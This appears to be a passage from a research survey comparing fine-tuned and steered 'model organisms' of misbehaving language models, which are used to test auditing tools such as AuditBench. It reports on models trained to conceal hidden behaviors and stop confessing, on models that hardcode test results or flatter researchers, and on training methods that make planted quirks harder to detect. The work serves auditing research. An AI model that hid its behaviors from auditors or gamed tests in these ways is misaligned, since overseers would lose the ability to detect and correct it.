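Most researchers who need a misbehaving model fine-tune one, which avoids the injected vector and the incoherence that comes with strong steering. But a detector can score well on fine-tuned models for reasons that have little to do with the misbehavior.

### Training a model organism

The most direct method is to collect chat transcripts in which an assistant shows the behavior, then train the model to reproduce the assistant's replies. Training lowers the loss −log P(*y* | *x*) for a reply *y* to a prompt *x*, which makes the reply more probable.

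Synthetic documents describe the behavior instead of demonstrating it. To give a model false beliefs about baking, a researcher can have another model write articles that recommend baking at 450°F, when the right temperature is about 350°F. Training on the articles uses the same kind of loss as training on demonstrations, but the model has to infer the behavior from the description.

Preference pairs give the model two answers to the same prompt, a chosen one *y*⁺ that shows the behavior and a rejected one *y*⁻ that doesn't. The usual method, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimizes

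−log σ( β [ log P(*y*⁺ | *x*)/P₀(*y*⁺ | *x*) − log P(*y*⁻ | *x*)/P₀(*y*⁻ | *x*) ] )

where P₀ is the starting model, σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to where it started. If the two answers differ only in the oven temperature, their shared style and topic mostly cancel out, so the model has less reason to learn them.

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected answers, so training can make both less probable. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, had this problem when they trained Llama 3.1 8B to favor aggressive treatment for young patients, whatever their condition. With plain DPO, the models chose the aggressive treatment in only 17% of test cases on average, and 43% of their responses contained no readable answer. Adding a term that directly rewards the chosen answer raised the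 rate of aggressive treatment to 63% and nearly eliminated responses without a readable answer.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare auditing tools on many organisms at once. Its 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some hardcode the expected test results when a programming problem is impossible and present this as a solution. Others invent citations about AI safety, and still others give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

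There are four models for each behavior. Two learned it from transcripts, half of which demonstrated the behavior and half of which were ordinary conversations. The other two learned it from documents about fictional tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behavior. The models often admitted the behavior when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained them further not to. They used an automated system to extract confessions, had a language model rewrite the answers without them, and trained the models on the rewritten answers. For half of the models they used KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization), which also penalizes the original confessions, and this made those models confess less often.

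The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens, then makes its ten guesses. A second language model judges whether any guess is right. Each combination of model and tool gets 16 runs.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. Adding text completion, in which the model continues raw text outside the chat format, helped most, raising the success rate to 58.0%. The success rate was 53.2% when the agent could make the model write the user's next message, and 51.6% when it could force the model to start its answer with particular words. All three tools depended on an auxiliary model that wrote many varied prompts, and the tools were no better than chat when the agent had to write the prompts itself.

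The way a model learned its behavior mattered about as much as the choice of tool. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models without KTO, but in only 22.2% on transcript-trained models with KTO. The five tools that read or changed activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models without KTO, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on models trained with KTO. Someone who tested only one group could therefore conclude that such tools help auditors or that they hinder them, depending on the group.

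Some tools seem to have succeeded by recovering the training data. Text completion reached 86.6% on the document-trained models without KTO, probably because a model trained on documents about PRISM-4 tends to write more of them when given raw text to continue. Similarly, the agent had the models that flatter Anthropic's researchers write the user's side of a conversation, and they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This was a valuable clue, but a model that had picked up the same favoritism in ordinary training might not invent such users.

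Success rates on AuditBench also depend on how well the agent uses its evidence. For the model that hardcodes test results, a sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the behavior. A more capable agent might learn much more from the same tool.

### Traces on unrelated text

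Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that an auditor can often tell what an organism learned without asking it about that subject. They studied 33 organisms built from seven models. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and six showed emergent misalignment after training on bad medical advice, extreme sports or risky investments. Six more played a guessing game with a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences.

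They ran each organism and its original model on 10,000 passages of web text unrelated to the training and averaged the activation difference at each of the first five tokens. To test whether the resulting vectors, written δ, contained information about the training, they inserted each one into a prompt that gets the model to repeat a word, a technique called Patchscope, and noted which words became likely. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training, depending on the organism and the model. For the cat-loving model, these words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Steering that model with the difference also turned a joke about a barista and a physicist into one about coffee for cat lovers.

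An agent based on GPT-5 used these results to guess what each organism had learned. It identified at least the broad topic or objective for 91% of the organisms with five questions to the models, and for 82% without any. An agent that could only chat with the models reached 39%, even with 50 questions.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cake, a model can lower its loss by representing cake all the time. They tested this by restoring the original model's activations along the direction δ and leaving everything else unchanged:

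*h*′ = *h*_fine-tuned − *P*(*h*_fine-tuned − *h*_base), with *P* = δδᵀ/‖δ‖²

This made all three models tested worse at predicting the fine-tuning data. Two got better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if the trace were overfitting. The third got slightly worse at it, but no more than it did after the same intervention along unrelated directions.

Adding unrelated text to the training data weakened the trace. Even 4,000 ordinary passages mixed with 40,000 documents weakened it substantially, and with equal amounts of each, no agent averaged more than 2 on a five-point scale. But the added text also weakened the false beliefs, especially in one small Llama model.

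These traces make some auditing methods look better than they are. Natural misbehavior arises in training on a wide variety of tasks, which does not push a model to represent one topic constantly. Minder and colleagues found few or no traces after ordinary chat training. A method that compares a model with an earlier version could therefore do well on narrow organisms and find nothing in a released model. It may also be detecting the topic of the training data rather than misbehavior. Frequent medical words may show that an organism was trained on medical text, but a model trained on sound medical advice might produce the same words. A fair test would include harmless fine-tuned models as controls.

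### One behavior, seven training methods

A different training method might reduce any trace left by training on a narrow topic. Szablewski and colleagues tested this with 61 model organisms based on OLMo 2 from the Allen Institute for AI and Gemma 3 from Google, each with about a billion weights. Besides the preference for Italian food, they planted a set of eight false beliefs about baking cakes and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts.

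Six of the seven methods start from a finished model and train it on transcripts, documents or preference pairs, alone or mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, integrated DPO, builds the quirk into a model's normal training. OLMo's training data is public, so the researchers could repeat its preference stage of 378,301 pairs with less than 2.5% of the data altered or added. Because the quirk was trained in during this stage, there was no separate round of training on it that could leave a signature.

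They also adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training so that the models showed each quirk at similar rates. Otherwise, models trained one way might be easier to catch only because they misbehave more often. AuditBench doesn't control for this. On 435 test prompts, every version's quirk rate came within 6 percentage points of the integrated version's, except for OLMo's document-trained cake models, which fell slightly short. As a further check, they gave ordinary answers from each model to a language model that didn't know the quirk. It did moderately well on OLMo's document-trained submarine models, so they left those models out of the main results.

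Szablewski and colleagues then tried four techniques for reading the activation differences. With activation oracles and steering, a language model then guessed the quirk. The other two techniques were the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. The logit lens applies the step that normally turns the last layer's output into next-token probabilities to activations from partway through the model. The Jacobian lens does the same after correcting for what the remaining layers would have done. The score for both lenses is the total probability of the quirk-related words among the 100 most likely words.

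Here are the logit lens scores at the last layer for OLMo's submarine quirk:

| Training method | Answers that show the quirk | Probability on related words |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 3.4% |
| Preference pairs, mixed | 77.5% | 9.5% |
| Preference pairs only | 74.9% | 20.8% |
| Transcripts, mixed | 76.6% | 16.2% |
| Transcripts only | 75.2% | 68.7% |

The model trained only on transcripts scored 20 times as high as the integrated one, although it mentioned submarines slightly less often. A developer who tested the logit lens on only one of these models could reach very different conclusions about how well it works, depending on which model they chose.

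The ranking changed with the quirk, the technique and sometimes the base model, so these results don't show that transcripts always leave the clearest signature. Most consistently, integrated DPO scored lowest or second lowest with activation oracles and steering, for all three quirks and both base models. The oracles identified the quirk in 10.8% of attempts on integrated models, compared with an average of 41.1% for all the trained organisms. The logit lens gave one exception, for Italian food, but the scores there were so low that they may be mostly noise.

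Chance in training explains little of the spread. When Szablewski and colleagues retrained the cake models with the data in a different order, the scores barely changed, although this is a weak check because most techniques already scored poorly on those models. The source of the data mattered more. The submarine quirk was harder to detect with the logit lens and steering when the training data used synthetic preference pairs instead of pairs adapted from existing datasets.

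These results all concern harmless quirks in very small models. Techniques that did not use the original model for comparison also generally did much worse. This matters because an auditor of a real model often has no clean version to compare it with.

### Learning from another organism's answers

Szablewski and colleagues found that distillation can hide a quirk using fewer resources. They had an organism, the teacher, answer prompts related to its quirk, then trained a clean model, the student, on the answers until it showed the quirk about as often as the teacher. They always used different base models for the teacher and student, because models with the same starting point can pass on traits through data that looks unrelated to those traits.

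They trained 96 students. Oracles identified the quirk in 16.3% of attempts on students of trained teachers, compared with 41.1% for the trained organisms themselves. The rate for students was 5.6% if the teacher had learned from preference pairs, 21.7% for documents and 28.9% for transcripts. Students may be harder to read than the trained organisms because they see the quirk only within the teacher's ordinary style of answering, without the unnatural text that trained the teacher. Students of models that were merely instructed to have a quirk were easier to read, but they showed the quirk more often where it didn't belong.

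An integrated run took four H100 chips about four hours, while ordinary fine-tuning took one older A100 about half an hour. Distillation takes much less compute even with two rounds of training, and it doesn't require the original training data.

However, a model whose quirk is hard to detect isn't necessarily a realistic test. Integrated DPO's resemblance to normal training is some independent evidence that it is realistic. There is less such evidence for distillation from another small model, and its low scores could come from an artifact that happens to hide the quirk. Even for integrated DPO, Szablewski and colleagues expect that fully realistic training would give significantly different results.

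### Does mixing in ordinary data help?

Studies disagree about whether mixing unrelated data into the fine-tuning set makes a quirk harder to detect. Minder and colleagues found that it consistently did, using a tenth as much unrelated data as Szablewski and colleagues later used. Szablewski and colleagues mixed in as much unrelated data as quirk data and ran eight comparisons with activation oracles. The quirk became clearly harder to detect in two, clearly easier in two, and changed little in four.

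Matching behavior rates may explain part of the difference between the studies. Minder and colleagues kept the number of documents fixed, so their diluted models could end up with both a weaker trace and weaker false beliefs. Szablewski and colleagues sometimes had to train a diluted model more on the quirk to match the rates. For example, the OLMo model that learned its Italian preference from documents alone saw 224 of them, while the diluted version saw about 576, at twice the learning rate. This extra training could restore the trace along with the behavior. The studies also used different detectors, different data and different text for collecting activations, which may have contributed too.

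Mixing can also do harm. Wang and colleagues found that adding chat data made an organism's written reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's in all six of their comparisons. With one dataset, 11.1% of the reasoning was in bulleted lists, up from 1.5% in the original. They recommend against mixing unless there is another reason for it. Even without mixing, the activation differences in their models revealed almost nothing about the training, so there was little for mixing to correct.

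### Damage beyond the planted behavior

Fine-tuning can make a model worse in ways unrelated to the behavior under study. Tan, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Your model organisms might be fried*, tested a range of released model organisms and found that most still did well on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge. But they had become considerably worse at following instructions, and their preferences were less consistent.

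They also examined a smaller set of AuditBench models, based on Qwen 3 14B. The document-trained ones mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional developer in 15.2% of 18,584 responses, although no prompt told them to play that role. In a sample of 300 such responses, 41% of the mentions were unrelated to the prompt. An auditor could learn a lot just by reading these.

One of AuditBench's developers replied that its main results come from the Llama models. Another commenter thought that most of the evidence of damage was weak and that the organisms were about as good at being assistants as before, but that their quirks were more prominent than is ideal for a test of auditing. Even if that commenter is right, the test is too easy. A third group in the same discussion reported a simple tool that ranks an organism's outputs by how much less probable they are under a trusted model. They say an auditor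 using it identified 73% of AuditBench's behaviors on average, more than with any other tool tested.

Wang and colleagues propose checking every organism against three criteria before using it:

- It shows the target behavior when the trigger is present, and rarely otherwise.
- It keeps its general abilities, which they measure with MMLU and with MT-Bench, a test of chat quality.
- Its outputs are natural, so that neither its reasoning nor its activations give away the training on unrelated prompts.

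The score for natural reasoning depends on how often a language model correctly guesses whether a solution to a math problem came from the organism or the original model. If it is right in a share *d* of cases, the score is 2(1 − *d*), capped at 1. Random guessing gives *d* = 0.5 and a perfect score.

Wang and colleagues applied these checks to 80 model organisms from an existing collection called Pando, each of which decides whether to buy a car according to a hidden rule. Pando's developers had trained them to answer only yes or no. Their chat quality had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's, and their reasoning scored 46.7%, which means the judge was right about 77% of the time. Wang and colleagues then retrained all 80 on the same rules with DPO, which restored much of what the models had lost.

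Retraining also affected how easy the rules were to find. An agent tried to work out each rule from ten of the model's decisions and the output of an interpretability tool. When that tool was the logit lens, the agent improved most on the models whose general knowledge and chat quality had recovered most. The validation scores accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the agent's improvement.

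Comparing the original organisms with one another is misleading because some rules are simpler than others. A simpler rule is easier to guess, and training a model to follow it does less damage. As a result, better chat quality went with better rule-finding for almost every tool, and even for an agent that saw only the ten decisions and couldn't have benefited from the model's abilities. Comparing how each organism changes with retraining removes this effect, because its rule stays the same.

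### Two kinds of closeness to a normal model

Wang and colleagues also reanalyzed 19 of the OLMo organisms that Szablewski and colleagues trained. Among models with the same quirk, the logit lens revealed more words related to it in those with better MMLU scores (a rank correlation of 0.76), better chat quality (0.61) and more natural reasoning (0.58). This seems to contradict the finding that more realistic training often makes a quirk harder to read.

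The two results concern different measurements. The correlations hold when the logit lens is applied to an organism's own activations, *h*_fine-tuned. For the activation difference, *h*_fine-tuned − *h*_base, the correlations were between about 0 and 0.2 for general knowledge and chat quality, and for activation oracles they were weakly negative. None of these was statistically significant. Szablewski and colleagues based their main conclusions on activation differences.

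Both patterns appear in the same submarine models. When the logit lens was applied to the difference between each model's activations and those of its original, the integrated model had the lowest score of the five, at 3.4%. On the models' own activations, it had the highest, at 0.08%, compared with 0.02% for the two transcript-trained models. One possible explanation is that a model with intact abilities may well represent submarines in a form that the logit lens can read, while its change from the original remains small or spread out. But scores below a tenth of a percent are within the range of noise, and a higher score doesn't mean that an auditor would find the quirk.

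The training method probably explains most of the correlation. Models trained with DPO did better than those trained on transcripts or documents on both general abilities and the logit lens, so DPO may improve each separately. On a new set of 163 models with medical biases, Wang and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the two. The Jacobian lens revealed more about models with a racial bias if they had kept more of their medical accuracy, but less about models with a gender bias if they had kept more of their chat quality. An organism that passes all three checks is therefore less damaged, but it could be easier or harder to audit than the one it replaces.

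### Comparing the flaws with those of steering

| | Steered model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial signal | The injected vector, which the tester knows exactly | A training signature, which the tester has to look for |
| Typical damage | Less coherent and less relevant answers | Weaker chat and instruction-following, often with normal knowledge scores |
| Preparation | Usually a few dozen examples and no training | From half an hour on one chip for a small model to thousands of examples for a large one |
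| Adjustment | Change α at any time | Train again, or merge with the original |
| Confinement | Affects every situation while the vector is on | Can misbehave only when a trigger is present |

The artificial signal is probably easier to control for in a steered model than in a fine-tuned one. A steering vector can set off a probe by itself, but the tester knows what the vector is and where it was added, and can design controls accordingly. Fine-tuning may leave a signature that is spread over many layers and also shows up in the text. The closest control is a second model fine-tuned the same way on harmless content, which doubles the work and may still not have the same signature.

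Testers can easily spot and discard garbled text from a steered model. A fine-tuned model's flaws are easier to miss, though not necessarily more serious, because the model can write fluently and pass a knowledge test yet still be unlike any model that a developer would release.

Fine-tuning is also more adjustable than it first appears. Wang and colleagues merge an organism's weights with the original model's:

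*W* = (1 − *q*) *W*_base + *q* *W*_trained

Here *q* works much like steering strength. For one model biased toward aggressive treatment of the young, lowering *q* from 1 to 0.8 left the bias about as frequent as before and moved the model's general abilities closer to the original's. At 0.6 and below, the bias was too rare to meet the researchers' standard. The useful range was narrow, as with steering, but merging needs no further training and lets a tester make several versions of the same organism.

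Fine-tuning is better suited to misbehavior that depends on circumstances, such as favoring one company's employees, while steering works better for a broad tendency that a tester wants to vary in strength. Neither method is generally more realistic, so the choice should depend on the misbehavior and the detector.

Fine-tuned models are an unproven stand-in for natural misbehavior, so steered test cases aren't validated just because a detector scores about the same on both. The two methods can also share a flaw. Narrow fine-tuning shifts a model's activations in a fairly constant direction, even on unrelated text, and so does a steering vector. A detector that responds to any constant shift could catch both and miss a model whose misbehavior came from ordinary training. If the scores disagree, the comparison doesn't show which one is misleading.

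Agreement would be stronger evidence if it held across organisms trained in very different ways, including integrated and distilled ones, because they would share fewer flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend this kind of variety for testing auditing tools because, they argue, nobody knows which training method best approximates the models that auditors will eventually face. For the same reason, even broad agreement can't replace a test on natural misbehavior.

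## How alike are steered and fine-tuned misbehavior inside the model?

A steered model can stand in for a fine-tuned one only if the two misbehave in similar ways. That could mean at least four things:

- Similar outputs: both models give the same kinds of bad answers, about equally often.
- Similar directions: steering and fine-tuning shift the activations the same way, which researchers usually measure by cosine similarity.
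- A shared cause: removing one direction from the activations stops the misbehavior in both models. For the steered model this is trivial, because removing the steering vector's direction undoes the steering. The real test is whether it also stops the fine-tuned model from misbehaving.
- Similar detector scores: a given detector rates both models the same.

The list runs roughly from the weakest claim to the strongest, but none of the four guarantees the next. Only similar detector scores would directly justify replacing fine-tuned test cases with steered ones, and researchers have studied this kind of similarity least. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) notes that steering researchers mostly compare steering methods with one another or with prompting, and seldom with fine-tuning. Most existing comparisons with fine-tuning concern emergent misalignment.

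### A direction taken from a fine-tuned model

In 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice. The resulting model gave misaligned answers 18.8% of the time when asked general questions, such as how to make money quickly. They subtracted its average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned answers, which gave one direction for each of its 48 layers. Adding a single layer's direction to the original model made up to 50% of its answers misaligned, a higher rate than fine-tuning had produced.

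To remove a direction, they projected it out:

*h*′ = *h* − (*v̂* · *h*) *v̂*

where *v̂* is the direction scaled to length 1. This sets the activation's component along *v̂* to zero and leaves the rest alone. In a second medical model, which training had changed at only nine layers, removing each layer's direction cut misaligned answers from 11.25% to zero. A single direction from that model also worked on one trained to recommend extreme sports, where it cut the rate from 20.2% to 4.5%.

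This is good evidence for a shared cause, especially because the direction carried over to a model with different training data. A small gap remains because the vectors they added and the vectors they removed came from different medical models. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that Soligo and colleagues also found cosine similarities mostly above 0.8 between directions from models trained on different datasets.

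In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for shared parts of the model instead of shared directions. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-3B on each of three kinds of bad advice. They then ranked 368 attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens, by how far each one moved the activations toward misalignment. Three of the top five heads were the same in all three models. Finally, they replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model.

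| Training data | Misaligned answers | Top five heads reset | Random heads reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The test used only nine prompts, but the effect in the financial and sports models is too large to be due to chance, so different fine-tuned models misbehave partly through the same heads. Nobody seems to have checked whether steering also works through these heads. Checking would take little more than steering the original model and resetting those heads to their unsteered outputs.

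### Directions that exist before fine-tuning

Steering and fine-tuning would resemble each other if both relied on a direction the model already had. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes the best-known version of this idea, the "persona vectors" of Runjin Chen and colleagues. They used contrasting prompts to compute vectors for traits such as being evil. These vectors predicted, and could control, the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning produced. On this account, a model trained on insecure code moves along an existing "evil" direction because that is easier than learning only to write bad code.

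Such directions seem to form early in pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted trait vectors from early checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B and found that they still steered the finished chat model.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested both adding and removing activation directions in Qwen2.5-14B. The original model read each answer in a set twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as careful. Since the answer was identical both times, any difference in the model's activations had to come from how the prompt described the speaker. Nadaf extracted a small set of directions from these differences before looking at any fine-tuned model.

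Adding these directions to the original model at increasing strength raised misalignment steadily from zero to 45.4%, while at least 98% of answers stayed coherent. A random vector of the same length had no effect. Removing the directions from a fine-tuned model eliminated only 36% of its misalignment (confidence interval 17% to 52%). The directions are therefore enough to cause the misbehavior, but they seem to account for only part of it in fine-tuned models.

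Nadaf also removed the directions throughout fine-tuning, and misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. This is much weaker evidence than the drop suggests, because the model also failed to learn the bad advice in the training data. It may have lost the ability to play a reckless adviser.

Fine-tuning can also cause misalignment through different internal features. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalized a model during training for using certain features linked to misalignment. With longer training, the misalignment returned, apparently through other directions in the same layer.

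### Fine-tuning as a constant vector

If fine-tuning did nothing except add the same vector everywhere, a steered model could copy it exactly. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that most of these studies use, comes fairly close to this by design. It freezes a weight matrix *W* and trains a small addition:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

In the simplest case, rank 1, *B* is a single column and *A* is a single row. For an input *x*, the output changes by (*A* · *x*)*B*, which is the fixed vector *B* times a number that depends on *x*. So the fine-tune amounts to a steering vector whose strength varies from token to token.

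In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that higher-rank fine-tunes can behave in much the same way. They trained Gemma 3 12B on tasks where a model learns something that its training data never states. For example, a model trained to pick the riskier of two options may later describe itself as a risk-taker. They fine-tuned only one layer, at rank 64, and compared the vectors that this change added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The pairwise cosines nearly all had absolute values close to 1.

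The following ratio gives a sense of how much of a fine-tune a constant vector can capture. If δ is the shift at one token, the best constant vector is the average shift, and it accounts for this share of the total squared shift:

‖average of δ‖² / average of ‖δ‖²

When there are many shifts, all of the same length, this equals their average cosine. A constant vector would miss little if the average were 0.95 and most if it were 0.3. But Wang and colleagues report absolute values, which would also be close to 1 if the fine-tune pushed in one direction on some tokens and in the opposite direction on others. Cosines also ignore differences in the shifts' lengths.

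A better test is whether the average vector has the same effect as fine-tuning. On a task about identifying a hidden function, it matched the fine-tune at early layers, though with more variation and worse generalization. Vectors trained from scratch matched or beat fine-tuning on every task without a trigger. However, vectors trained on the function task with different random seeds had low cosine similarity to one another, so quite different vectors can produce the same outputs. None of the tasks involved misbehavior, apart from a preference for risk.

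*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports that fine-tuning causes a constant shift in activations, even on unrelated text. This shift also fits this account, since steering with it produced text like the training data.

### What a single-layer fine-tune loses

Another group tried to do the same for emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on insecure code one layer at a time. Tuning layer 21 or layer 41 alone made the model clearly misaligned, while tuning layer 51 had almost no effect. They then averaged the resulting shift at each layer over text from an unrelated task and added that average to the original model.

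This is an unusually clean test. If training changed only one layer, adding the exact shift at every token would reproduce the fine-tuned model, because the later layers are the same. Anything a constant vector fails to reproduce must therefore come from how the shift varies between tokens or between kinds of text.

Steering with the average shift only partly reproduced the fine-tuned models' misbehavior. The steered models gave similar kinds of bad answers, such as contempt for women and authoritarian plans for ruling the world, along with some suspicious code. But the researchers had to multiply the shift by about 150 at layer 21, 35 at layer 31 and 20 at layer 41, and steered models that were as misaligned as the fine-tuned ones were less coherent. At layer 51, the shifts were very consistent from token to token, yet steering with their average caused no misalignment, so a consistent shift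 isn't itself a sign of misbehavior.

The need for such large multiples suggests that steering produces the same answers by a different mechanism. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, found the same thing on two harmless tasks, putting verbs into the past tense and translating English into Spanish. They compared the steering vector with the natural change in activations when a prompt contains correct examples of the task. The effective vectors were 77 times as long as the natural change in a Qwen model and 26 times as long in a Llama model. When they scaled the vectors down to the same length as the natural change, the effect nearly vanished.

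### What cosines can and can't show

Steering and fine-tuning can produce similar behavior even when the cosines between their directions are low. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) compared steering vectors with the directions that LoRA learned. For training on general instructions, the average cosines were between 0.01 and 0.03, so the directions were nearly perpendicular, yet the methods produced similar behavior on most tasks.

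Soligo and colleagues trained a model with a single rank-1 adapter, so that its vector *B* was in effect a steering vector for misalignment. This vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with their main misalignment direction at the same layer. But when they steered with each vector separately, the resulting changes in later layers had a cosine similarity of 0.42. Later layers seem to turn quite different inputs into partly similar results. A detector that reads activations might therefore pick up two unrelated shifts at one layer and partly similar ones ten layers later.

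A high cosine between two steering vectors also doesn't reliably mean that they affect behavior in similar ways. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering toward one behavior changed others in three models. The cosine between two steering vectors explained at most 19% of the variation in these side effects. Among pairs of behaviors where steering toward each one significantly changed the other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. For example, steering one model toward thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering it toward admitting uncertainty made it less thorough.

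### One misalignment direction or several?

Li and colleagues argue that the high cosine similarities between fine-tuned models come from the kind of data researchers happened to use. Bad medical, financial and sports advice all have the same format, in which a user asks for advice and the assistant gives it. When they compared models fine-tuned on this advice with models fine-tuned on code, the similarity mostly disappeared.

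| Base model | Training data compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and odd tastes in art | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |

The last row is the most informative because it has the same content in a different format. Much of what looks like a misalignment direction may be a direction for giving advice.

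They also tested for a shared cause. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction at one layer cut this to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%. They don't report the effect of removing a random direction, so some of that increase could come from general disruption to the model. Still, the increase is hard to reconcile with a single direction causing all emergent misalignment.

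*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) also found that misalignment directions differed by domain, with no common direction for evil. An independent researcher compared vectors from six fine-tunes of Llama 3.1 8B and found three clusters. The vectors from two medical models from different groups had a cosine similarity of 0.85, while the vector from one of them had a cosine similarity of −0.24 with that of a model trained to swear. The researcher concluded that there are several independent mechanisms, which seems too strong given how often unrelated vectors have related effects. In the same experiments, vectors from the swearing and malicious models were 57% to 64% as effective on the advice models as on the models they came from, which is odd if the mechanisms have nothing in common.

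Even the internal signs of a single fine-tune may be unstable. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports only limited evidence that emergent misalignment has stable ones. It also found that a surface feature, response length, largely explained why a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once.

The safest assumption for someone making test cases is that a steered model may resemble some fine-tuned models but not others. A model steered with a vector from medical advice probably resembles a model trained on financial advice fairly well and one trained on insecure code poorly. Cao and colleagues induced misalignment in Qwen3.5-27B with vectors from all four of these kinds of data, so using several vectors takes little extra work.

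### Why subtracting can work when adding doesn't

In some experiments, a vector is far better at suppressing misbehavior than at causing it. In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) fine-tuned four small models on insecure code and computed the activation difference for each. The table shows how many of 115 answers contained stray code.

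| Model | Original | Vector added | Fine-tuned | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4 | 14 | 70 | 32 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4 | 4 | 83 | 32 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4 | 4 | 49 | 28 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 4 | 4 | 55 | 17 |

Subtracting the vector removed stray code from between 21 and 51 answers, a drop of 18 to 44 percentage points. Adding it to the original model had no effect in three of the four cases. Random vectors of the same length changed almost nothing in three models, though in Gemma the result depended on the random seed.

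This seems to contradict Cao and colleagues, who caused plenty of misalignment by adding an activation difference, also from insecure code. But the experiments have little else in common:

| | Syed | Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 1 to 3 billion weights | 4 to 32 billion |
| Layers steered | The last one | Two to four neighboring layers, such as 22 to 25 of 64 |
| Tokens steered | The last one of the prompt | The whole prompt and three tokens of the answer |
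| Strength | Up to 1 | 3 |
| Outcome | Stray code | Coherent answers to harmful requests |
| Increase from adding | 0 to 9 percentage points | 8 to 56 points (StrongREJECT) |

Differences in steering strength may explain much of the disagreement. At a strength of 1, Cao and colleagues also got almost no misaligned answers (0.3% of requests).

The outcome measure probably matters just as much. The steered models that Cao and colleagues tested put far less programming content into their bad answers than the fine-tuned ones did. Steering reproduces stray code worse than any other part of the behavior, so the steered models might have looked nearly normal by Syed's measure.

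The choice of layer may be the most important difference. Steering in the middle of the model affects everything computed afterward, but a vector added after the last layer, at the last token of the prompt, can directly affect only the first token of the answer, because no later layers carry it further. In a fine-tuned model, changing that first token may be enough to stop an answer from opening with code, and the rest then continues as prose. In the original model, a slightly different first word rarely leads to code.

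There is also a more general reason why a direction can be necessary without being sufficient. Suppose fine-tuning makes two changes, *a* along the steering vector and *b* in everything else, and the chance of misbehavior is

*P* = σ(4*a* + 4*b* − 6)

where σ again maps any number to one between 0 and 1.

| Model | *a* | *b* | Chance of misbehavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 0.2% |
| Steered, strength 1 | 1 | 0 | 12% |
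| Fine-tuned | 1 | 1 | 88% |
| Fine-tuned, direction removed | 0 | 1 | 12% |
| Steered, strength 2 | 2 | 0 | 88% |

Removing the direction from the fine-tuned model lowers the misbehavior rate by 76 points, while adding it to the original model raises the rate by only 12. This difference comes entirely from the threshold, since *a* and *b* matter equally. Doubling the steering strength makes the steered model misbehave exactly as often as the fine-tuned one, although it still lacks *b*. A detector that measures *b* would therefore catch the fine-tuned model but miss the steered one.

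The asymmetry can also run the other way. If either of two changes is enough to cause the behavior, adding one will cause it, but removing one won't stop it because the other remains. This may explain Nadaf's results, in which adding the directions produced 45.4% misalignment but removing them eliminated only a third of the misalignment. So a vector's ability to suppress misbehavior in a fine-tuned model is a poor guide to how well it will produce test cases.

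### Triggers and plans

Many of the behaviors people worry about are conditional. A steered model can have a trigger, even though the steering vector is the same for every prompt and so can't contain a rule like "only if the user is called Alice".

Wang and colleagues trained a single vector to make a model choose risky options when a trigger was present and safe ones otherwise. They always added it at the last token before the answer, and on new examples of the same kind it was right almost every time. Their tentative explanation involves attention. A head decides how much to draw on an earlier token by comparing a query *q* from the current token with a key *k* from the earlier one. Ignoring some scaling, adding *v* changes the comparison to

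*q* · *k* + (*W*_Q *v*) · *k*

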